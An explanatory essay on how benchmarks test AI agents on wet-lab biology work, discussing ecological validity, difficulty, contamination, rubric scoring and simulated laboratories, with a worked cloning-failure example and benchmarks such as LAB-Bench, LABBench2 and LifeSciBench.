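# Ecological Validity, Difficulty and Contamination Resistance in Tests of AI Agents on Laboratory Work

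## How tests of AI agents on laboratory work are built

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks for laboratory work measure how well a language model does the thinking part of experimental science, such as reading results, working out why an experiment failed and deciding what to try next. The model usually acts as an agent, meaning it works through several steps with tools such as a command line, files, web search or laboratory equipment. Much of the task material comes from wet labs, where people handle physical samples and reagents.

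Several kinds of organisation build these tests. They include OpenAI, which trains AI models; Benchling, which sells software in which scientists keep their laboratory records; FutureHouse, a research organisation that wants to automate science; and Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce test tasks for others. Builders generally want tasks that resemble real work, are hard for the right reasons, and have answers that were not in a model's training data. It is difficult to achieve all three at once.

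### The kinds of laboratory task

In the simplest tasks, an agent reads what an instrument or a culture plate shows. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 such tasks, in November 2026. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments together with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and the agent receives gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks on average, against 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Astra correctly told two patterns of bands apart but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, and so picked the wrong colony. In another, it overlooked some colonies on a plate, counted some empty spots as colonies, and ended about 12% above the reference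 count. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss this kind of ambiguity, which seems right because researchers publish the gels they think are clear enough.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines troubleshooting as identifying the probable causes of a failed or odd outcome, plus the fix or the diagnostic step that would tell those causes apart. Builders often make such tasks by planting an error in a working protocol, the written procedure for an experiment. *LabCompiler* (2026) sets a stricter task, in which a system must repair a faulty protocol without a list of possible corrections and without damaging the sound parts.

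An agent can also analyse a dataset. The technical paper *GeneBench-Pro* describes this work as a chain that starts with raw data that may contain errors, runs through statistical steps that depend on one another, and ends in a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) notes that, besides running the software, researchers have to judge whether a pattern reflects biology or noise and whether the data can answer the question at all.

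Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decision points from real wet-lab records in drug discovery and genomics. (This benchmark is from Gamow Labs and is unrelated to FutureHouse's older LAB-Bench.) At each point, the agent sees the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. Across five agents, answers met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something is and 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. With 20 tasks and one run per task, the percentages are rough, but the gap is probably too wide to be all noise.

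Finally, an agent can write the script that controls a robot. Few other laboratory tasks can be checked as directly, because the script can be run. One task in *ABC-Bench*, a set of biosecurity tests, requires code for a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes. In three validation experiments, the builders ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, and it assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

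### From a failed experiment to a score

Suppose a molecular biologist wants bacteria to make a fluorescent protein. She has the protein's gene, about 700 base pairs of DNA, and a plasmid, a ring of about 2,700 base pairs that bacteria copy as they grow. She uses PCR, a reaction that copies a stretch of DNA many times, to make linear copies of the plasmid. She then joins these copies to the gene, a step called DNA assembly, puts the product into bacteria and spreads them on a plate. The number of colonies that grow is a common first measure of success. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, human scientists used colony counts to compare cloning reactions that GPT-5 had proposed.

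Her plate has plenty of colonies. She picks eight, extracts their plasmids, and cuts them with enzymes that should release the gene. Then she runs the pieces on a gel, a slab through which an electric field pulls short pieces of DNA further than long ones. A successful colony would give two bands, at 2,700 and 700 base pairs. All eight lanes have a single band at 2,700. She also noted that a control plate, which received opened plasmid but no gene, grew about as many colonies as the real one.

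The problem is probably that she never destroyed the original DNA rings used as the PCR template, so they also entered the bacteria and produced colonies. The enzyme DpnI would have removed them, because it cuts DNA that carries a chemical mark added by bacteria and leaves the unmarked PCR copies intact.

To make a benchmark task, a builder first gathers a request in the scientist's words, a gel image, notes, and perhaps a file with the plasmid's sequence. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) has 65 tasks on planning and making DNA constructs. In 50 of them, the agent gets a request, sequence files for up to eight starting plasmids, and notes on their properties. A few of the other 15 come with gel images or sequencing data.

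The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs it on the task and collects its answer. In the cloning benchmark, each agent had up to two hours in an isolated computing environment with Python and DNA-analysis libraries. It could connect only to its own provider, and it wrote its answer to a designated file. The same company's protocol benchmark allowed web search. Web access can change what the test measures, because an agent might solve the failed assembly by finding someone else's account of it.

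How an answer can be marked depends largely on its form. In the 50 cloning tasks, the agent writes its protocol in a formal language with 42 operations, and a simulator executes it. The protocol passes if it runs and ends with one isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence, whatever steps it used. There is no such target when the task is to work out why an assembly failed. The useful answer is then an explanation and a remedy in ordinary prose, which somebody has to read to mark.

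The reader needs an answer key, the result or decision that the benchmark treats as correct. In this example, the correct diagnosis is leftover template and the correct fix is DpnI. For the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks and the criteria for good answers. Sivakumar and colleagues instead compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments, and based the key on the differences. Scientists really made these changes, but they may not have been the best changes available.

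A rubric breaks the key into criteria that a marker can judge one at a time. In the protocol benchmark each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and receives a mark $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2, where 1 is partial credit. The score of an answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i 2w_i}$$

Suppose an agent reads the gel correctly, but blames the failure on too little of the gene in the reaction and recommends adding more. With invented weights, the marking might go like this:

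| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the gel: no colony carries the gene | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Names leftover template as the cause | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the control plate as evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recommends DpnI before the next attempt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the control plate in the repeat | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The answer earns 8 of 24 points, or 33%, although following its advice would waste the scientist's week. Because partial credit can reward answers like this, some builders add a pass mark. OpenAI set it at 70% for LifeSciBench, whose rubrics average 25 criteria per task, and reports the pass rate beside the average score. The pass rate can be much lower than the average score. On 109 tasks, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the rubric credit but passed less than 20% of the time.

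Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a language model, called a judge model, usually marks them against the rubric. For the protocol benchmark, Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also one of the nine models under test, and showed it each criterion separately. When they had Claude Opus 5 mark 20 of the tasks again, the two judges gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level, though Opus gave slightly higher marks. That consistency is decent, but both judges may make the same mistakes about what a good answer looks like. Sivakumar and colleagues express the same reservation about the judges in their cloning benchmark.

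An agent's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. On the 50 cloning tasks with a simulator, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of its attempts but solved 36 of the tasks (72%) at least once in ten attempts. The higher figure matters to a scientist only if they can tell which protocols work.

### LAB-Bench

Many of these design choices were reactions to an earlier test, FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, which appeared in July 2024 with 2,457 questions. Most scientific benchmarks at the time measured knowledge, but FutureHouse wanted to test whether models could carry out research tasks, which it divided into eight categories.

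| Category | What the model must do | Need for tools |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Extract information from research papers | Often |
| SuppQA | Find information in papers' supplementary files | Often |
| DbQA | Retrieve entries from biological databases | Often |
| SeqQA | Manipulate DNA and other biological sequences | Often |
| FigQA | Reason about a scientific figure | None |
| TableQA | Reason about a table | None |
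| ProtocolQA | Troubleshoot a laboratory protocol | None |
| Cloning Scenarios | Answer multi-step questions about molecular cloning | Often |

Every question was multiple choice, because FutureHouse did not yet trust models to mark open answers in most categories. To suit what models could handle, the builders also pasted DNA sequences into the prompt instead of supplying files, and showed figures as images separate from their papers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, describes these choices as concessions to easier grading and to the models of the time.

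In 2024, all the models scored well below the human participants in every category, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had slightly higher precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) than the humans on TableQA. On FigQA, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance. The comparison favored the humans, who could use any tool except AI chat programs, while the models had no tools. FutureHouse predicted that models with suitable tools would catch up in some categories.

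By 2026, Laurent and colleagues could point to several categories in which models were above the human level or near saturation, meaning that the best models scored too high for a test to separate them. Scores on the Cloning Scenarios had also passed the human baseline, but DbQA remained difficult. By then, models had become more capable in general, and developers had begun to run them as agents with search and code.

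It is less clear how much it means that models have overtaken the human baseline. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that can rule out two has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, even if it can't work out the answer. FutureHouse saw this from the start in the Cloning Scenarios, where some models beat chance on precision by declining the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones. The human baseline on these scenarios was also weak, because participants often decided that the work was not worth their time. FutureHouse estimated that each of the 41 scenarios would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

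FutureHouse also predicted that an AI system with high accuracy on these scenarios would probably be useful as an assistant to molecular biologists. The later cloning benchmark gives some reason for caution. Long after models had passed the human score on the multiple-choice scenarios, the best system completed 30.6% of attempts when it had to produce whole designs and protocols. Picking the right option about a cloning plan is evidently much easier than writing a plan, although the two scores are not directly comparable, because many of the newer tasks involve an awkward constraint such as repeated sequences. An assistant that fails most of the newer tasks could still be useful.

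### Where the three criteria conflict

Ecological validity is how closely the tasks, materials and conditions of a test match those of the work it is meant to represent. Difficulty is how likely a given population of models or people is to fail a task. Contamination is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to material that gives away the answer. A good test resists contamination, and FutureHouse withheld 20% of LAB-Bench to monitor for it.

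The builder might take the failed assembly, with its real gel and notes, from a published paper that also describes the fix. A model trained on that paper may name DpnI from memory, without using the gel. The model can fairly draw on the general knowledge that leftover template causes empty colonies, which any trained biologist has, but recalling how this particular case turned out isn't troubleshooting. A correct answer alone doesn't show which of these the model did.

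A test builder might instead invent a case by deleting the DpnI step from a working protocol and writing notes to match. No paper contains the answer, but the task loses much of the realism of an actual case. The builder chooses which clues to include and probably leaves out the smeared lane, the old batch of cells and the mislabelled tube that a real notebook might contain. Unless someone runs the altered protocol, the answer key is also only a prediction that omitting the step would produce the gel described in the task.

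*LabCompiler* combines validated public protocols containing planted defects with protocols by student teams in the iGEM synthetic-biology competition, in which experts identified the students' own errors. The cloning benchmark takes 50 tasks from laboratory notebooks and 15 mostly from published studies. All eight systems scored higher on the 15. This gap does not establish whether answers had leaked, because the two sets also differ in what the agent must produce and in how the builders score it.

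Making a test difficult can conflict with its other aims. Leftover template is a common mistake, and a strong model may well recognise it at once. A builder who wants a harder task can remove the control plate from the notes, but this mostly makes the cause impossible to establish. The builder can also choose a more unusual failure, but the test is then less typical of ordinary bench work. Sivakumar and colleagues chose their protocol tasks to be difficult, and they acknowledge that the scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work.

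## Ecological validity: whether the task resembles the work

A test's ecological validity, meaning how closely it matches the work it represents, depends on which work that is. The failed DNA assembly resembles the usual work of a molecular biologist who builds her own plasmids, but not that of a company team that orders finished plasmids from a supplier.

### What the term means

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century with a narrower meaning. He used it for the correlation between a cue an organism can sense and a fact about its surroundings that it can't sense directly, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020). For example, a biologist can't see leftover template in a tube, but she can count the colonies on her control plate. In Brunswik's sense, the ecological validity of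 that count is how strongly it correlates with leftover template across the assemblies people run in practice.

Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean something closer to what Brunswik called "representative design". Psychologists already tried to test a representative sample of people. Brunswik wanted them to sample tasks and situations in the same way, from a target environment they had described beforehand, so that they could use ordinary sampling theory to generalise. Later psychologists conflated representative design with what he had called ecological validity.

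The older sense still matters for benchmarks. Suppose that in real laboratories leftover template causes a crowded control plate six times in ten, and something else, such as a degraded antibiotic, causes the rest. A benchmark builder who plants errors could easily write a test in which leftover template is always the cause. Every task would look real, but an agent that jumps to the usual explanation would do better on the test than in a real laboratory.

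Modern definitions tend to be broad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ecological Validity* entry covers both how well a research setting represents real environments and whether its results generalise to them. The second is usually called external validity, which is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and situations. If an agent correctly diagnoses 80% of the failed assemblies in a test, the external validity of that result depends on whether the agent does about as well on failures from other laboratories. A close match between the test and the work is a reason to expect a similar figure in those laboratories, but it doesn't guarantee one.

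Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from ecological validity, which they define as how closely the measurement setting resembles the setting in which people use the model. A test can have one without the other. If a task uses a real gel and the agent remembers the paper it came from, the task is realistic but the score measures memory. Computer-drawn gels might test band reading quite well even though they look like nothing in a laboratory.

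A test builder can add a message from a postdoc and the brand of her kit to a textbook question, but the agent will still need only the textbook to answer it. Psychologists call this surface resemblance "mundane realism". *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argued that it matters less to generalisation than the meaning people attach to the situation and to their own actions in it. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably whether the task requires the same steps as the work, such as looking at a gel.

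### Sampling tasks from real work

A task's realism is easier to check in parts. One can ask how the builder sampled the task from real work, how raw the materials are, how much of the method the prompt reveals, what form the answer takes, and who judged how closely the task resembles the work. A task can be realistic in some of these respects and artificial in others.

Test developers usually ask experts to write the tasks. For LifeSciBench, OpenAI surveyed practising scientists about the workflows they use most often and grouped the replies into seven categories, such as analysis, design and troubleshooting. The 173 writers, who all had a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, then wrote tasks to fit these categories. The categories reflect the kinds of work that scientists do, but the writers invented the individual problems. *LifeSciBench*, the technical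 paper by Liu, Ho and colleagues, adds that every task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. That rule is sensible for a test, but it excludes the many laboratory decisions on which good scientists disagree.

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, instead asks scientists to contribute workflows from their own research. Contributors made 920 proposals for the first release. Reviewers approved 464, contributors built 386, and 70 became tasks. To be accepted, a workflow needed a result that a program could check and had to be one that current agents did not already solve easily. Specialists in each field also judged whether it was scientifically valid and realistic. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30.0% of its attempts, the highest rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.4%. Because reviewers excluded workflows that agents already solved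 easily, these rates do not estimate how much of a scientist's computing an agent could take over. Only eight of the 70 tasks are in biology, and all 70 are done on a computer.

Sivakumar and colleagues drew the 149 tasks in Benchling's protocol benchmark from changes that scientists had made to 96 published protocols in Benchling's software. Each task gives the agent the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist might put it to a chatbot. The most common types are checking a plan (38 tasks), interpreting a measurement or result (35) and troubleshooting (29). Sivakumar and colleagues point out that an expert who invents a task will suggest plausible changes to a protocol, but that real changes also depend on earlier results and on the reagents and instruments available.

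Someone still has to decide which edits are worth asking about and write the questions, already knowing the answers. Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, describes part of this work as separating a scientist's idiosyncratic choices from sound reasoning. At least two reviewers with PhDs and bench experience then rated each task, and only tasks rated highly for relevance, soundness and accuracy were kept. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Some of the failures Singhal reports sound like bench problems, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. Nobody measured how well human experts score, so it is hard to say how far 59.2% falls short of a competent scientist's score.

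Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) come closest to Brunswik's representative design in *K-Bench*, from K-Dense, a company that runs a scientific agent on the web. They drew 200 user sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept only the user's first message, word for word, with any attached files. They dropped 22 sessions that did not finish under all nine models, partly because some models refuse certain requests on safety grounds. Of the remaining 178 requests, 70% came with at least one file, and 59 were in the life sciences.

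This is a random sample of what K-Dense's users ask an agent to do, which may differ a lot from scientists' daily work. Real requests have no answer key, so three judge models marked the work on a ten-point scale, where 8 meant that a scientist would accept it with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues trust the general ordering of the models more than the absolute scores, and they leave the top place undecided. They contrast their approach with RealClawBench, a set of 281 tasks from software developers' sessions with agents. RealClawBench includes only tasks whose results a program can check, which makes its scores more reliable but its sample less representative.

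These benchmarks also differ in what the agent receives and returns, and in who vouches for the realism.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it returns | Who judged the realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | A prompt, often with files | One written answer | 453 reviewers who had not written the tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | A research workflow on a computer | Files such as analyses, simulations and code | Specialists in each field |
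| BenchBench-Protocol | A question and a published protocol | One written answer with reasons | At least two reviewers per task |
| K-Bench | A user's first message and attachments | A reply and any files the agent made | Nobody, since the requests were real |

How much of the method a prompt specifies is harder to tabulate. One of LifeSciBench's example tasks supplies gene-activity data from a slice of a cervical tumour. The prompt instructs the agent to sort the measured spots into four groups with a named algorithm, label the main cell type in each, recommend one or two targeted therapies, and report four specified statistics. The data are raw enough, but a scientist would normally have to decide how many groups to use and which statistics mattered.

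Hints in the prompt can change the result considerably. Reilly and colleagues did not tell agents which parts of the laboratory records mattered, and one-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use. A test that includes such a hint therefore does not measure whether agents would use that knowledge without help.

### LABBench2: one question in three forms

It is rarely possible to say how much realism alone changes a score, because realistic tasks usually differ from artificial ones in several ways at once. LABBench2 has one of the few clean comparisons. Its set of questions about scientific figures, FigQA2, and its set about tables, TableQA2, each come in three forms:

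- In the image form, the agent gets the question and a picture of the figure or table.
- In the paper form, it gets the PDF of the whole paper and has to find the right figure or table in it.
- In the search form, it gets only the question and has to find the paper as well.

Each form has 101 figure questions and 100 table questions. The questions and correct answers stay the same across forms, so a difference in scores must come from what the agent has to do to reach the evidence. For both figures and tables, Laurent and colleagues found that models did best when given the image, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to search. They were impressed by how well the models read figures, and especially tables, that were given to them directly, but finding the right paper and then the right figure inside it remained a substantial problem.

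The search form requires more steps, but it isn't clearly the most realistic of the three. A biologist with a question about a figure often has the paper open already. To make the search possible, the question writers had to include enough detail to identify a single paper. They also had to choose facts that appear in the figure but not in the main text, where authors usually describe their important results. These rules keep the test fair but produce questions that few scientists would ask.

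Greater realism does not always lower scores. LABBench2 gives the agent DNA sequences in the prompt or in a file, or requires it to retrieve them from a database. On short sequence tasks, models did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file, and very badly when they had to retrieve it. But on the cloning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with files when they had tools. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this is because the sequences often run to 3,000 base pairs or more, which is awkward to handle in a prompt. There are only 14 cloning tasks, so the difference may be partly chance, but the explanation makes sense, since scientists keep long sequences in files for much the same reason.

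The whole benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks. Its builders tried to make it more realistic than LAB-Bench in several other ways. To choose which biological databases to cover, they used a language model to identify where the data in 1,000 recent papers came from or was deposited, then adjusted the list by hand to reach 43 sources. They also added questions about patents and clinical trials, and a set in which the agent must explain why experts excluded particular studies from a systematic review. At launch, web search and code greatly helped agents find information in the text of papers, patents and trials, but the database questions remained among the hardest.

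Laurent and colleagues also found that models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench across the task types that both contain. They attribute the gap to more faithful task framing, which they say includes open answers and the need to find papers and read files. Some of the gap surely comes from this framing. For example, FigQA2 by default requires models to search for the paper, while LAB-Bench showed them the figure. But two other things changed at the same time.

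The answer format is one of them, because models can no longer pick up points by guessing among options. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and on the rest it guesses among $m$ options that it can't rule out. Its scores would be

$$\text{multiple choice} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{open answer} = k$$

Changing the format alone would then lower the model's score by $(1-k)/m$. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options would drop from 55% to 40%. If it can usually narrow the choice to two, it would drop from 70% to 40%, and a 30-point drop is within the range that Laurent and colleagues report. Open answers are more realistic, because researchers diagnosing a failed experiment aren't given four options. But the part of the drop caused by the format is weak evidence about whether models struggle with papers, files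 and databases.

The questions changed too. The figure and table questions are all new, the troubleshooting questions use longer and more complex protocols, and the database questions cover more obscure entries so that models can't answer from memory. An obscure entry makes the test harder and protects it from contamination, but looking one up isn't necessarily more typical of laboratory work. Separating the effect of the new questions from that of the open answers would require giving the same models the old questions with open answers and the new questions with multiple-choice options. The literature questions would be a good place to start, because some of them are LAB-Bench questions in open form.

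### Raw files and expert ratings in LifeSciBench

A similar problem affects the most striking comparison in LifeSciBench. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those that come with files or web links. Files may not explain the whole gap of 17 percentage points, but they probably explain some of it, since Liu and colleagues saw failures most often when a model had to extract information from a large file or a complex figure and then use it in a decision.

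However, the two groups contain different tasks. A writer who attaches a dataset is likely to ask for an analysis, and the hardest tasks were concentrated in analysis and one other kind of work. Some of these tasks might be just as hard if the writer had typed out the relevant numbers. The models also received the files through different interfaces. The size of the gap also depends on the model, since GPT-5.5 fell by only 8 points, from 29.9% to 21.9%. A controlled comparison, similar to LABBench2's figure questions, would run each gel-image task twice, once with the image and once with the bands described in words.

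LifeSciBench has unusually extensive evidence on whether its tasks look realistic to experts. Its 453 reviewers had an average of 12 years' experience, and 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic life-science work, 86.8% of them strongly. Probably few of the tasks, then, are clearly unrealistic. But agreement was so high that the ratings can hardly distinguish a fairly realistic task from a very realistic one, and the reviewers did not rate any other benchmark for comparison.

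A reviewer who looks at single tasks also can't tell whether the whole set is representative. A scientist might plausibly face every task, yet the set could contain far too many difficult puzzles and hardly any routine checks. The interaction can also be unrealistic. LifeSciBench allows one answer and no clarifying questions, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people nearly always use these models over several turns. In the failed assembly, a good colleague would probably first ask whether the biologist had used DpnI.

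### Whether more realism makes a better test

Many builders treat realism as an obvious improvement. Their reasoning seems to run roughly as follows:

1. People use benchmark scores to predict how well an agent will do in laboratory work.
2. How well an agent does depends on the conditions in which it works.
3. A score therefore predicts better when the conditions of the test are closer to those of the work.
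4. Builders can tell how close the conditions are.

If all this is right, a builder who makes a test more lifelike makes it better, other things being equal.

There is good evidence that conditions matter. The three forms of the figure questions show this for AI models, and psychologists say much the same about people. *Ecological brain* gives the example of a person looking for the way out of a supermarket, who might use the tills as a landmark or, if the place is crowded, ask someone. There is less evidence that tests predict performance at work better when their conditions are closer to those of the work. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unrealistic test scenarios explain some of the gap between AI systems' test results and their performance in use, but adds that the most compelling examples tend to come up at practitioners'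 meetings and are difficult to cite.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experiments need to resemble everyday life. Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that an experiment doesn't have to predict anything about everyday life. Researchers can create an artificial situation to test what a theory implies for that situation, or to show that something can happen at all. One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with monkeys and artificial mothers, some made of wire mesh and some of terry cloth. Wild monkeys never meet such mothers, but the experiment still tested the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger, and the results counted against it.

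Benchmarks can be useful in the same way. An agent that misreads a clean, cropped gel will probably misread a smeared one, so an artificial test can expose a weakness with little effort. The image form of FigQA2 helps show whether an agent that fails the search form is bad at reading figures or only at finding them. But Mook's defence works only when the benchmark's builder makes an equally limited claim. OpenAI says that LifeSciBench measures whether AI systems can support realistic research tasks, so its results need to generalise.

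Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, accepted that results should generalise but denied that lifelike methods are the way to achieve this. They were answering Ulric Neisser, who had complained that laboratory research on memory ignored the questions ordinary people find interesting. In their view, real situations vary in so many uncontrolled ways that a result from one may not hold in another. They described a study in which a researcher kept records on a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia and later asked his wife how often various things had happened, such as posting a card. The study showed little about memory beyond the fact that she remembered better than people who had not been on the trip.

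Banaji and Crowder's counterexample was an experiment by Landauer and Bjork, in which people memorised made-up names on a screen. They remembered more when the gaps between repetitions grew steadily longer. The set-up was artificial, but anyone who has to learn something can use the result. Banaji and Crowder concluded that artificial methods are acceptable if the findings generalise well enough, and that complex phenomena need more experimental control.

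*On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), a reply published two years later, objected to the comparison of psychology with chemistry because living beings, unlike chemicals, adapt to their surroundings and also choose and change them. Part of this objection applies to AI agents, although they are not living beings, because an agent with tools decides which files to open and what to search for. A test that provides only one cropped figure leaves out those decisions.

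Banaji and Crowder expected the same laws of memory to hold in the laboratory and outside it, but nobody has found comparable laws for AI agents. The drop in performance from the image form to the search form shows how poorly success in one format can carry over to another. Their worry about uncontrolled variation still applies to small benchmarks, since twenty decisions from a few projects could easily reflect the quirks of those projects. Benchmark builders can address this as Brunswik proposed, by sampling many situations from a defined population, without making the tasks any less lifelike.

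Holleman and colleagues object that researchers call experiments natural or artificial, simple or complex, without saying what they mean, which makes it hard to tell how realistic a test is. They cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century over Edward Thorndike's studies of how cats learned to escape from boxes. His critic Wesley Mills said that cats in small enclosures could not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the context they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". In their own field, they would rather study how people pay attention while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room than study "real-world attention".

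The case for realism still stands, but a builder has to specify which work the test represents. A claim to offer "realistic biology tasks" is too vague to check. A builder could instead claim that the test covers the cloning failures academic laboratories encounter in a year, and that it gives the agent the notes and gel images their scientists would have. A critic could then count how many such failures involve leftover template, compare that with the test's tasks, and point out what is missing.

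Whether a more lifelike test better predicts real-world performance has to be measured. Neuropsychologists face the same question, because a patient's score on an abstract task may not show whether the patient can still cook or shop. Some now check scores against observations of patients' behaviour and patients' own reports. Liu and colleagues similarly propose correlating LifeSciBench scores with the results of studies of AI systems in working research groups. If an artificial benchmark predicted those results as well as a lifelike one, builders could avoid the extra work of making tasks lifelike.

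## Realism of experiments: simulators, recorded data and physical laboratories

Most of the tests described so far end once the agent has given its advice. An agent might recommend repeating the failed assembly with DpnI, and a judge model marks the recommendation, but nobody runs the repeat. The biologist would run it, count the colonies and then decide what to do next. To test an agent on that cycle, a builder needs something that returns a result when the agent requests an experiment.

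### What can answer a request

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) orders the options from least to most realistic: fixed results, simulators and replays of recorded measurements, a model of one particular laboratory, and the laboratory itself. Builders can also have a language model play the laboratory, which Wan and Zhu use as a comparison. The table shows what would happen in each case if the agent asked to repeat the failed assembly with DpnI.

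| What answers | Source of the reading | Response to the DpnI request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Measurements made before the test | None |
| Simulator | Equations or written rules | A computed colony count, if the builder wrote a rule for leftover template |
| Replay | Recorded measurements | The real count, if somebody once ran this exact repeat |
| Language model | General knowledge | A plausible count that may not fit this laboratory |
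| Model of one laboratory | The laboratory's records and calculations based on them | The recorded count, or an estimate from similar plates |
| Physical laboratory | The experiment | A real count, a few days later |

The order is only rough. A simulator can respond to many requests with computed numbers, while a replay of recorded data gives real measurements but only for experiments that somebody has already run.

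Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, chose simulators because wet-lab experiments cost too much time, expertise and equipment. They used 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, each of which lists some substances and the reactions between them. In a simple case, an enzyme $E$ binds a starting material $S$ to form a complex $ES$, which releases a product $P$ at the rate

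$$\frac{d[P]}{dt} = k_{\text{cat}}\,[ES]$$

The square brackets stand for concentrations, and $k_{\text{cat}}$ sets how fast the complex releases the product. The agent doesn't see the reactions. Its only experiment is to choose new starting concentrations. It then receives curves of how every concentration changes over time and tries to work out the missing reactions. The equations don't model errors such as a mislabelled tube or a bad batch of enzyme, so the agent has little reason to doubt its measurements.

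Replaying recorded data gives an agent real measurements instead of simulated ones. In the biosensor task of *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), the agent orders three rounds of ten designs from a pool of 677 and receives the value that the original researchers published for each. Five of the benchmark's six tasks work this way. The sixth, on catalysts, takes its readings from the source study's model. The best agent succeeded in 72% of its trials. Wen and Liu plan to connect the same ordering system to a physical laboratory later, and agents would use it in the same way. However, the system doesn't let an agent measure a design twice, and repeating the measurement is often the first thing a scientist does with a surprising result.

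A language model used as a simulator will respond to almost any action, but its numbers may be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a software environment, an action and the code behind that action, and asked them to predict the new state. When the action changed nothing, the models were right at least 97% of the time. When it changed one or two things, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 22% of the time, and with seven or more changes only 4%. These figures are somewhat harsh, because the scoring demanded an exact match and the models ran without extended reasoning. But a laboratory action usually changes several things at once, and no code specifies the result. Moving liquid between tubes, for example, alters two volumes and often a concentration.

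Language models also simulate users in tests of other agents, which raises the same doubt about realism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulators with 451 real people. Simulated laboratories need a similar comparison with real ones.

### TwinLab-Bench's environment

Wan and Zhu tried to combine the flexibility of a language model with real data. Their benchmark has 52 tasks: 20 in the life sciences, 20 in the physical sciences and 12 in engineering. All but three adapt the records of a real laboratory, such as an open notebook or raw instrument files. For each task, they choose a cutoff in the record. The tested agent receives the notes, data and interim conclusions from before the cutoff, and the rest of the record serves as the answer key, which they call the hidden truth.

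The agent requests experiments in ordinary language, specifying the materials, settings, order of steps and number of repeats. Together, the laboratories support more than 100 kinds of action. Experiments normally use up a limited budget, which is one of several ways Wan and Zhu control difficulty. The agent submits a report at the end. In eleven tasks, the agent cannot run experiments and only analyses existing records.

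A second agent, called the TwinLab agent, plays the laboratory. It handles each request in three steps:

1. It searches the laboratory's files for a basis for the result, often combining several records.
2. If the record contains the requested condition on comparable material, it takes the recorded value. Otherwise it runs a calculator, which is a fixed program that the builders wrote for this task from the laboratory's own data, for example by fitting a physical model to its measurements.
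3. It writes the numbers in the instrument's own format and attaches a real image if there is one that matches.

The software adds separate random noise to each sample, matching the variation in the laboratory's repeated measurements. It also keeps a record of the session, so a sample that the agent has used up remains unavailable.

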